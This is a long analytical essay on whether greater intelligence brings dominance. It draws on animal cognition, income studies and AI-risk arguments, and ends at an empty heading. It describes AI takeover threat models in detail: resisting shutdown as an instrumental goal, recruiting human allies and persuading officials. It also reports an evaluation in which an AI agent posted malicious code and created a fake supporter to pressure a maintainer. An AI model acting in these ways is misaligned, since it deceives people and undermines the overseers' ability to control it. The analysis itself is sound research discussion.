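# Does greater intelligence lead to dominance? Evidence from ecology and human history, and what it means for AI risk

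## What the question asks and what would count as evidence

The claim under test is that when two parties differ widely in intelligence, the more intelligent one ends up controlling the other. Several past events seem to support it: humans spread across the world while many large animals died out, the Neanderthals disappeared, and a handful of European states conquered much of the globe. Writers on AI argue that humans control the fate of gorillas because humans are smarter, so machines smarter than humans would come to control the fate of humans. This is usually called the second species argument.

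*Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, sets the reasoning out in steps. When people and animals want the same land, people tend to get it, because they are more cognitively capable. So if another "species" with better cognition appears, humans will lose control over the future, and AI will be that species. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, calls this "very far from airtight logic" but still uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, lists seven similar chains from six speakers. These run from AI matching human cognition, through humans becoming unnecessary, to AI taking over the dominant role on Earth.

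If greater intelligence generally leads to dominance, then building something much smarter than humans is dangerous in almost any circumstances, and safety depends on not building it or on getting its aims right. If intelligence is one advantage among several, safety also depends on the circumstances, some of which people can change.

### Cognitive advantage and dominance

One party has a *cognitive advantage* over another if it is better at learning, predicting, planning and solving new problems. The parties can be animals, species, societies or AI systems. This is close to how biologists use the term "cognition". *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the mental processes by which animals gather, accumulate and use information about the world.

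Neither definition mentions winning, and that is deliberate, because the best-known definition in AI comes close to doing so. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who set out their account in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), take intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, draw the consequence: if two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. Well, of course it will. If intelligence just means getting what you want in most settings, the claim is nearly true by definition and ecology has nothing left to test. (Only nearly, since a high average across environments guarantees nothing in any one of them. A zoologist outperforms a crocodile almost everywhere, and is still badly off in the river.)

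Other definitions separate intelligence from resources more sharply. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes Wang's definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter considered a version of this definition and judged the mention of limited resources "either superfluous, or wrong". That may be true for grading machines, but anyone asking whether intelligence brings power has to separate what a party can work out from what it already owns. Otherwise, land, weapons and allies would count as intelligence. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes an essay that similarly splits "intelligence" into capability and power.

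*Dominance* is the power to settle a conflict of interest in one's own favour, whether or not the holder uses it to harm the other party. Researchers in animal behaviour use the word more narrowly. In their standard definition, given in *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022), one individual consistently wins repeated aggressive encounters with another, which yields by default instead of escalating. That definition describes individuals rather than species, but some of it carries over. Dominance is a relation, so it makes little sense to call a party dominant without saying over whom. It also requires a conflict. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, as AI Impacts points out, but it is not clear that they dominate moths in any sense, presumably because the two have so little to fight over.

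Strauss and colleagues also report that an animal's rank depends on its own traits, chance and social setting. They describe a form of power called "leverage", which comes from controlling something that others cannot take by force, so a party can have it even if it loses every fight.

Meetings between unequal parties can end in several ways:

- elimination, where one party disappears as a population, through killing, displacement or absorption;
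- subjection, where the weaker party survives on terms that the stronger one sets;
- domestication, where the stronger party feeds the weaker and controls its breeding, as people do with cattle;
- avoidance, where the weaker party keeps out of the way, for instance by feeding at night;
- indifference, where the two share a place and want different things from it;
- mutual benefit, as when honeyguide birds lead people to bees' nests and eat the wax that people leave behind;
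- exploitation of the smarter party by the simpler one.

Malaria parasites have no nervous system, yet they live off a species that has sequenced their genome. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, told a conference in 2025 that a baby controlling its mother is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Whether parasites refute him depends on what "control" means, since they don't determine their host's goals in general but routinely win the one conflict that matters to them.

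### Three links

The second species argument needs three things to be true, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Greater cognition gives greater power.
2. Greater power leads to the elimination or subjection of the weaker party.
3. What held among animals and human societies holds for AI.

It is quite possible to accept one and reject the next. Humans have enormous power over sparrows and mostly ignore them, which is a point in favour of link 1 and against link 2. The doubts also compound. Someone who gives link 1 a probability of 80 percent, and gives each later link 80 percent on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 51 percent. (This is not an estimate of AI risk, since AI could do great harm by routes that need none of the three.)

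Link 3 is the only link that fieldwork can't settle. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against it, on the grounds that animals such as chimpanzees evolved a drive to grab resources and keep rivals away from them because they had to compete under natural selection. On this view, AI is instead selected for usefulness to its users, which pushes it towards being submissive and even sycophantic.

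Hinton nevertheless predicts, in Rogelberg's report, that smart AI systems will quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. Everitt and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this kind of prediction. An agent that survives and has more resources is better placed to achieve almost any goal, so agents with very different final goals will often share these intermediate ones. If that is right, a machine needs only goals and enough foresight to start competing for resources, not an evolutionary past. The dispute is therefore about where the wish for power comes from. Animals are poor evidence on that because an evolved drive and a reasoned plan would look much the same in their behavior.

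### Predicting, deciding and being enough

"Intelligence wins" can mean at least three things. It can mean that intelligence predicts success on average across many cases. It can mean that intelligence was decisive in one case, so that the same party with the same numbers, weapons and luck would have lost without it. Or it can mean that intelligence is enough by itself, whatever the other side has. People shift from one meaning to another without noticing, usually to a stronger one.

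Suppose there are 200 contests over territory, each between two sides that differ in both intelligence and size.

| | Contests | Smarter side wins | Duller side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter side is the larger | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Smarter side is the smaller | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| All contests | 200 | 120 | 80 |

The smarter side wins 60 percent of these contests, so intelligence does predict success. Size predicts it better, since the larger side wins 160 contests, or 80 percent. Intelligence is not enough by itself, because the smarter side loses 70 times in 100 when it is outnumbered.

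Intelligence was decisive less often than the number of victories suggests. A larger side wins 90 contests in 100 when it is more intelligent than its opponent and 70 when it is less intelligent. If the two sets of contests differ in nothing else, and greater intelligence never turns a win into a loss, then about 70 of those 90 victories would have happened anyway, and intelligence made the difference in about 20.

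In real animals, one trait can cancel the benefit of another. Sol and colleagues describe research on great tits in which females that solved a task laid larger clutches than females that failed it, but were also more likely to desert their nests. Overall, natural selection favoured problem-solving little or not at all, although counting only eggs would have suggested a benefit.

In real data, unlike in the invented table, nobody can also be sure that the rows differ in nothing else. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* lists this as a major drawback of comparing living species, because the comparisons yield correlations, which cannot establish causes.

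### Where the evidence misleads

Most large comparisons of animal intelligence measure brains rather than intelligence itself. They do this because, as Healy explains in *Adding the neuro to cognition*, brain sizes give researchers some access to species that nobody keeps in captivity, and perhaps even to extinct ones. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2024) links brain size directly to dominance, stating that humans developed much bigger brains, "leading to effective world domination".

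Mammal brains range from 0.04 grams in the Etruscan shrew to 10 kilograms in the sperm whale, according to *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, but mammals' cognitive abilities vary far less. Humans do not have the largest brains, nor the largest in proportion to their bodies, as *One Biology and the Status of Humans* notes. Researchers therefore often use relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body mass. Humans score very high on this measure, with brains about seven times as large as expected for a mammal of their body mass. But *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that the measure ranks capuchin monkeys and gorillas in the wrong order.

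Absolute brain size is also an imperfect measure of intelligence. In one common test, an experimenter hides food in the same place several times and then, in full view of the animal, hides it somewhere else. The animal has to stop itself from going to the old place. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, report that several species of the crow family, with tiny brains, do about as well as great apes, which do well. Asian elephants, which had the largest brains in the comparison, never learned to pass the test.

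Brain size still has some value as a measure of intelligence. Loyant and colleagues also cite an analysis in which it was correlated with tool use, social learning and innovation in both mammals and birds, and a study of 39 carnivore species in which relative brain size predicted success at solving a problem. According to *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, the link weakens as researchers compare more varied animals. Counting neurons instead might help, but *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* describes the evidence for that as ambiguous even in primates.

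Results also depend on the analyst's choices. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, gathered brain sizes for 1,473 bird species and found that published datasets often disagreed about the same species. When they modelled brain size in crows and their relatives, the results changed with the measure of environmental variability they used. With one measure, birds that stay in one place all year had larger brains than nomadic ones, and variability made no difference. With another, which covered 46 species instead of 59, brain size was related to variability but not to movement.

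Random error in a measure usually makes a real relation look weaker than it is, so a study that finds no benefit from large brains is weak evidence against link 1. Freedom to choose among models makes it easier to find *some* relation, so a single positive study is also weak evidence for link 1. Testing animals directly helps but does not remove these problems. Pheasant chicks that were slower to unlearn an old association survived better after release, and Sol and colleagues cannot tell whether flexibility harmed the faster chicks or the test fails to measure flexibility.

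The human case is the most impressive evidence for the claim, but it is a sample of one. Humans have large brains, along with language, gripping hands, fire, long childhoods, cooperation with strangers, and knowledge that outlives the people who discovered it. No other living species has all these traits, so there is nothing to compare humans with. AI Impacts lists the counterargument that human power may rest on communicating and storing information rather than on how clever individuals are. In the invented table, humanity looks like one victory from the top row, and we cannot tell from one victory whether it was among the 70 that would have happened anyway or the 20 that would not.

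Animal studies can't simply fill the gap either. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, argue that the traits that make humans unusual are unlikely to be the ones that distinguish other species from each other. They also complain that researchers rate animals on a list of human talents, asking whether crows are like apes but never whether apes are like crows.

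Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that the usual verdict on human success is circular, because humans define success by the things intelligence produces and then conclude that intelligence is the key to it. He prefers to ask how long a lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years, and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000. The warning about circularity is fair, but longevity is not a measure of dominance. People catch horseshoe crabs and draw their blood to test medicines for contamination, and the crabs' long survival as a lineage gives them no power to prevent it.

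The record of conquests has a different fault, because victories are more likely to be written down than failures or peaceful contact. A victory that founds an empire leaves chronicles and monuments. An expedition that starved after landing may leave no record, and the same is true of two peoples who traded for three centuries or stayed on their own sides of a river. If a chronicler of the 200 invented contests had recorded only the smarter side's victories, later readers would find 120 wins and no defeats, and would conclude that the smarter side always wins. Correcting for this means deliberately looking for failures and for encounters that led to no conquest, and checking what other advantages the winners had in each success. Even a complete record would need careful reading, because encounters between human societies are evidence about the effects of technology and organisation, not innate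 intelligence.

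## The case that the smarter party takes control

The case for this position rests on one example, humans, and on an account of why the example should repeat. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, sets it out most carefully. Human intelligence, he observes, lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. He then argues that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all the following:

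1. People build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs are autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals are misaligned with human ones: they aim at outcomes that people would not want, at the expense of what people do want.
4. Such AIs gain control of humanity's future.

The shorter version from AI Impacts has no premise about what the AIs want, so the argument depends entirely on the history of humans and animals. Carlsmith's two-sentence version assumes that AIs would be "more powerful than humans", so it doesn't test whether greater intelligence leads to greater power.

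Ngo uses the history mainly to support premise 4, that misaligned AIs would gain control, and he qualifies even that premise. He concludes that the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them and how well humans cooperate. He is still more confident of premise 4, given the others, than of the two premises about goals. He is least confident that AIs will be agents with large-scale goals. He also concedes that intelligence did not produce human success by itself. People had a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", without which "we wouldn't have gotten anywhere". Human history therefore suggests, at most, that intelligence brings power to a party that wants something.

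### Apes and off switches

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of this argument in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He compares Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 symbols, with the physicist Ed Witten. He argues that the differences between their brains must be fairly minor, because only about 250,000 generations separate them from a common ancestor and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve. Yet those differences took one lineage "from broken-off tree branches to intercontinental ballistic missiles". A chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man, but its fate depends more on what humans do than on what chimpanzees do.

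Bostrom doubts the common answer that humans could just turn a dangerous machine off. He asks why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals never did the same to humanity, since they had reasons to and humans can be killed. He explains that a human is "an intelligent adversary" who anticipates threats and plans around them, and that a superintelligent machine would be much better at this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar argument in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He writes that people can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat the champion Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

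The comparison with Go shows that knowing what would count as winning is different from being able to win. But Go players start with the same board and stones, whereas people start out owning the buildings, power supply and chips that an AI needs. The chimpanzees are also a weak precedent. As far as anyone knows, no chimpanzee has ever thought of shutting humanity down. Their inaction is evidence of what chimpanzees can't plan, but only weak evidence about a weaker party that builds the stronger one, sees the danger coming and openly discusses switching it off. Bostrom makes a stronger point in passing when he asks where the off switch to the internet is. A system is hard to turn off once people depend on it, even if it isn't intelligent.

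In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell starts from the fact that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines of substantially greater intelligence. Russell thinks they could. He told CNN in 2023 that developers could build systems meant to help bring about the future people want, but that start out not knowing what that future is. Bostrom likewise called himself "fairly optimistic" that a superintelligence could share human values and so be safe even after escaping. Both men expect a superintelligence to be able to win a conflict with humans, which is dominance as defined earlier, but whether such a conflict would ever happen depends on the superintelligence's goals.

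Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a stronger claim. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The titles of its first and sixth chapters, "Humanity's Special Power" and "We'd Lose", outline the second species argument.

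The most recent prominent statements of this case come from the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton compared a human supervising a much more intelligent machine to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". He added that there are "not many examples in nature" of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones. That is true, but if species seldom control one another at all, examples of more intelligent species controlling less intelligent ones will be rare too. Testing whether intelligence leads to control requires comparing how often each occurs, and Hinton addresses only one. His analogy is also imperfect because a tough adult has advantages over a five-year-old besides intelligence.

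Paul Christiano, who gave the lectures, helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. He said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him describing a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and "call[ing] the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. A few days later, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is a reasonable chance that AI systems developed within a year would leave humans with "very little chance" of competing with or controlling them. He put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

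Those numbers are one expert's judgement, and they depend heavily on how fast AI is advancing, which we can't learn from apes. The US military in his comparison can overpower a private person because it has more people, more weapons and better organisation, not because it is cleverer. Anyone who argues that the smarter party takes control therefore needs to explain how an advantage in intelligence leads to advantages like these.

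### How intelligence could produce the other advantages

The explanation is that intelligence is the ability that finds and makes other advantages, such as weapons, allies and money. Bostrom credits humanity's dominant position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" rather than to muscles or teeth. He adds that our brains are also responsible for complex social organisation and the build-up of technical, economic and scientific advances. On this view, it is no objection that humans beat other animals with spears and teamwork, because intelligence produced both.

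Bostrom expects machines to become better than people at inventing weapons and other technology, and to work on "digital timescales". A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Signals in the brain travel at most 100 metres a second. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse.

An AI could gain allies by persuading people. Bostrom's example is an employee who gives her account details to someone claiming to be from the IT department. Christiano described a larger-scale case in a lecture, which Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. He said an AI working against a government could recruit human allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals". If the government then tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was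 causing the trouble or the government was abusing the AI.

A small instance of this has already happened. Field recounts that in a 2026 safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the project's human maintainer obstructed it, the agent, which had been given no ally, created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable. One fake supporter is far from an army, but this is the kind of step the mechanism predicts.

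If this mechanism works, how much humans own at the start matters little. Suppose a newcomer has a thousandth of the established side's resources, and its greater intelligence lets it double that ratio every year. After *t* years the ratio is 2^*t* / 1,000, so the newcomer draws level in about ten years. If it starts with a millionth, it needs about twenty.

The calculation assumes that the newcomer keeps growing faster, which it won't if it runs short of something that thinking can't produce, such as a permit or the results of a year-long experiment. It also assumes that the established side leaves the newcomer alone for ten years in which the established side could still win. Most of Ngo's conditions for premise 4 are about whether that happens. Transparent systems make a growing threat easier to notice, constraints slow it, and cooperation lets people act on what they see. Speed matters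 most. Christiano described AI going from relatively moderate effects to "superhuman" in a few months, and at that pace the established side might get no usable warning. A lead in intelligence can therefore become a lead in everything else if the smarter party has enough time and nobody interferes, and both conditions depend on the situation rather than on the smarter party itself.

### Harm as a side effect

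Critics suspect that this argument attributes animal urges to machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker complained that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said that AIs would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replies that nobody needs to build it in, because self-preservation is one of the intermediate goals that Everitt and colleagues describe as useful for almost any objective.

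The harm then comes from whatever the machine does on the way to its goal. In one of Bostrom's examples, people tell an AI to make humans smile. While it is weak, it does amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it finds that taking control of the world and sticking electrodes into people's facial muscles works better. In another, an AI given a hard math problem turns the planet into a giant computer to think harder, and treats humans as a threat because they might interfere. Bostrom calls these "cartoon examples" and says things won't go wrong in these particular ways.

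A builder who drains a marsh destroys the frogs' habitat without having anything against them. Humans could face the same problem after an AI takeover. Christiano warned that many people could die shortly afterward if humans were "unable to maintain a habitable environment".

Russell's reply answers the charge of projecting human psychology onto machines and gives a reason to expect conflict without hatred, but it doesn't establish how large the conflict would be. A machine with a modest goal that takes few resources to achieve has little reason to take much from anyone. The cartoon examples rely on large goals, such as keeping all of humanity constantly grinning or solving a problem that requires a planet. The amount of harm depends on premise 2, the one Ngo trusts least, which holds that the AIs will have large-scale goals.

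### The threshold reply

Elephants have larger brains than gnats but do not rule them, which seems to count against the claim that intelligence brings power. Defenders of the second species argument answer that their claim is about one particular step rather than every increase in brain size. That step is to an intelligence general enough to make tools for situations that its owner's ancestors never faced. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evolution could not have built the skill of making skyscrapers or moon rockets into human genes, because no distant ancestor had to make one. People must therefore get such skills from something more general. The reference article *general intelligence* describes it as "significantly more general than chimpanzee cognition".

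The threshold also answers the objection that calculators beat everyone at arithmetic but have not taken control. Russell puts the calculator among the arguments that "hardly merit refutation", which is a little unfair, since it forces his side to specify which abilities count. He responds more fully to Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who argues that intelligence has many dimensions and so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, which is "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees. A party can cross the threshold without being better at everything.

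Some research on primates makes a threshold more believable. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, the researcher Cantlon says that humans differ from other primates by degree, but that differences of degree in cognition lead to differences in kind. On this account, human intelligence depends on general capacity rather than one or two special skills. However, this does not show how much power greater cognitive ability brings.

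If only general, tool-making intelligence counts, as this reply holds, then comparing other animals, such as elephants and gnats, can neither refute nor support the second species argument, and humans are the only confirming case left. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert, arrives at a threshold because it lacks other confirming cases. Chimpanzees share their habitat with leopards and are presumably smarter, but they do not control the leopards, which kill them fairly often. To do better than "a sample size of 1", the post looks for a pattern of smarter animals controlling less smart ones, reports none, and concludes that something qualitative must separate humans from the rest.

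One case can be enough evidence if people understand the mechanism well. Nobody had tested the design of the Hiroshima bomb before it was used, but physicists were right to expect it to work because they could calculate how much uranium they needed. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for general intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no formal definition of it and are "unsatisfied too". Without a measure, the only way to set the threshold is to put it just below human intelligence, and the human case can't then confirm the threshold because it was used to set it.

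A further difficulty is that humans have already crossed this threshold, so the fate of chimpanzees, which haven't, doesn't obviously apply to people facing a smarter AI. Defenders can reply that a second threshold lies above the human level. The post calls that "a genuinely open question", and its author has seen no reason to be, say, 90 percent confident of it. Commenters suggested candidates, including the ability to copy oneself. Training a human expert from scratch takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI might copy itself in seconds or minutes. Another commenter thought no second threshold was possible, because a species either accumulates knowledge over generations or doesn't, and after that the only remaining difference is speed.

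Alternatively, defenders can say that above the threshold every further increase in intelligence brings an advantage, because a smarter toolmaker makes better tools. This is the same mechanism as before, and testing it would take two parties who were both general toolmakers but differed widely in intelligence. Living humans don't differ enough. Bostrom himself argues that on a scale running from mice through chimpanzees to machines, the "village idiot" and Ed Witten are almost side by side. Comparing Neanderthals with modern humans might work, if anyone could establish how intelligent Neanderthals were.

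The timing is also a problem for the threshold reply. The writer David Chapman, whom a commenter quotes under the same post, objects that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that their power began to grow only a few thousand years ago, apparently through culture. If he is even roughly right, either the threshold isn't a property of individual brains or a species that crosses it can take an extremely long time to gain power. The threshold reply does answer the objection about elephants, but it leaves the second species argument as a conjecture with a plausible mechanism and one example.

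### Two senses of "intelligence"

In a 2021 article in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, Müller and Cannon criticized the use of the word "intelligence" rather than the comparison with animals. They reduce the case for existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In Russell's illustration, making a self-driving car a better driver won't lead it to refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

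Müller and Cannon think that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The premise about human control concerns *general* intelligence, meaning abilities that at least match those of humans in every relevant respect. The premise about goals concerns *instrumental* intelligence, meaning skill at reaching whatever goals one has. General intelligence includes ethical reasoning, since humans do it. A machine with general superintelligence would reason about ethics far better than humans can, and would presumably see that it is wrong to kill everyone to make paperclips.

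They illustrate this with a superintelligent program whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI expect such a program to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why its reasoning would stop before it reached the thought that killing all humans is bad, and write that "the line seems to be arbitrary."

The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the original argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), where he says that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He argues that the Go program can consider whether killing all humans is bad, but that intelligence also helps an agent avoid false beliefs. For this program, "bad" would mean "leads to fewer wins at Go", so the belief that killing all humans is bad would be false.

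Reflection wouldn't change the machine's goal either. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether it ought to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Häggström allows for special cases, such as a more powerful machine that threatens to smash the maximiser unless it changes its goal, and offers it a hundred quadrillion paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then change its goal because that would lead to more paperclips.

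Häggström admits one serious gap in his argument, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. Müller and Cannon would be right if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if discovering them compelled it to act on them. Häggström is sceptical that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out. He also grants that his reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a stable final goal. Even if all three conditions held, humans might not be safe, because the objectively right course could be to convert all available matter, including people, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

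Häggström has the stronger argument about harm, because Müller and Cannon need three contested philosophical claims to all be true, and he needs only one of them to be false. But neither side tests whether intelligence brings power. Müller and Cannon question what the machine would do with control, while Häggström's repair, like Legg and Hutter's definition, makes control follow from intelligence almost by definition. It remains to be shown that being better at learning, predicting and planning brings control when somebody else already holds the land, the weapons and the off switch.

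## The case that intelligence is one advantage among several

Other writers accept that intelligence helps but deny that it reliably brings power (link 1 of the second species argument). They see intelligence as one advantage alongside money, allies, numbers and legal standing, so a less intelligent party can win by having more of the others. Katja Grace (2022) makes this case most fully in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She guesses that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but can't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

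Grace's shortest argument is that elephants "have not in any sense won over gnats". They don't rule gnats, and she doubts that they control their surroundings any better. The second point is debatable, since elephants push over trees and dig water holes that other animals drink from. But they do this with their weight and tusks, and an equally clever animal the size of a gnat could do neither. The example counts against a general rule that bigger brains bring control, but not against the threshold reply. Grace uses the case of humans to answer that reply.

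### A genius in the Stone Age

Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of today. Alice could spend a whole day fetching a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. He can do this largely because people shared and accumulated knowledge over generations, a process studied in research on cumulative culture. He also benefits from better coordination. Alice can hope for an occasional meeting of several tribes, while Bob has banks and instant messaging. Grace observes that today's geniuses live much like other people in the same society.

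Alice and Bob differ far more in their societies than in their intelligence, so comparing them can't show that intelligence matters little. A chimpanzee in Bob's apartment couldn't order the drinks, because using what Bob's society provides also takes intelligence. But the comparison does show that intelligence isn't enough by itself, even at the top of the human range.

Grace infers that a machine with human-level intelligence and nothing else would do about as well as Alice, producing a "piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Access to modern society would help it enormously, but would not make it as powerful as that society. Someone twice as smart as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology that anyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann "did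 not reduce it to an afternoon". She says that anyone who expects a machine somewhat smarter than one person to invent better weapons than the Manhattan Project did is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

### Intelligence and income

Grace also asks how closely power follows intelligence among people today. She cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people, earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with very high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world".

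Clearer Thinking reports that Ng and colleagues combined eight datasets in 2005 and found a correlation of 0.27 between cognitive ability and salary, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both roughly follow bell curves, the smarter of two people picked at random earns more only about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if ability and salary were unrelated.

An average like this could hide a stronger effect among the most successful people, who have most of the power. The evidence on them conflicts. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the scores of 59,387 Swedish-born men on a military intelligence test, taken at 18 or 19, with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Fortune (2023) reports that ability rose with pay up to about 600,000 kronor ($57,300) a year and then levelled off, and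 that the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the group just below them. Ability also didn't explain differences in prestige among the most prestigious professions, which include accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament (Linköping University, 2023).

The economists Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found a different pattern in records of more than 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway. According to their abstract, which the blog Marginal Revolution quotes in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the link between earnings and ability was steepest among the highest earners. Men in the top 1 percent of earners scored on average one standard deviation (about 15 IQ points) above men with median earnings.

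It would therefore be rash to say that intelligence stops mattering at the top. But the Finnish and Norwegian results also fit Grace's position. Some high-scoring men earned very little, whereas hardly any top earners had the lowest scores. Intelligence seems nearly necessary for great success in those countries, but far from sufficient. All these studies cover only men in three similar countries. Income is also an imperfect measure of power, since a member of parliament can change the tax law even if an accountant earns more.

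### What other people allow

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, thinks that power comes mainly from having enough authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. The most powerful people also don't have the most intelligence if it means skill with abstract ideas, since "physicists are not running the world." Games such as Go are a misleading guide to power because their designers removed everything except strategic reasoning.

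One reader replied by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader meant that a trait can matter a great deal without being the only one that matters, and the Finnish and Norwegian figures suggest the same.

Grace applies the same reasoning to AI. A person's power depends on whether anyone employs them, pays them or listens to them, and on whether they are a citizen or the president. An AI's power will similarly depend on the permissions, accounts, tools, money and legal standing through which it can act, and people may choose to grant it few of these. Even if its work sells for a fortune, its owners get the money. Nobody can yet check what an AI values, so an employer may sensibly prefer a person with good software even when the AI would do the job equally well.

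The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their view of AI on the distinction between intelligence and power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that power is what matters about AI's effects. They dispute that more capability leads to more power, which is the first step in the typical argument that AI will escape human control and take over. In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that many limits on an AI's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

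Narayanan and Kapoor had said that intelligence is not well defined across species. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies on behalf of the forecasters who wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. It cites a spoof paper that uses the same kind of reasoning to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human, since a long thin snake and a hot air balloon make "larger" hard to define too. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the complaint about definitions, but it doesn't address the claim about power, because we can't infer from Mozart's greater intelligence what he could do if less intelligent animals controlled the food supply.

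The forecasters have a better answer to that claim. They expect the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, to determine how fast AI spreads. They also think a laboratory with superintelligence could use it to get around other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. A laboratory could plausibly obtain permits this way, but not the results of long experiments.

A lot therefore depends on how persuasive a machine can become. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom", and notes that it varies by task. Nobody can play tic-tac-toe better than a competent adult, and AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people do. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project doubts that human ability is near the limit, since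 there was no evolutionary pressure to push it that far. Withholding affordances is a strong defence if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Otherwise, its strength depends on how well the people withholding them can resist persuasion. Grace imagines untrusted AIs that speak so well that there is "a constant risk of people willingly handing them power".

### More intelligence or more control

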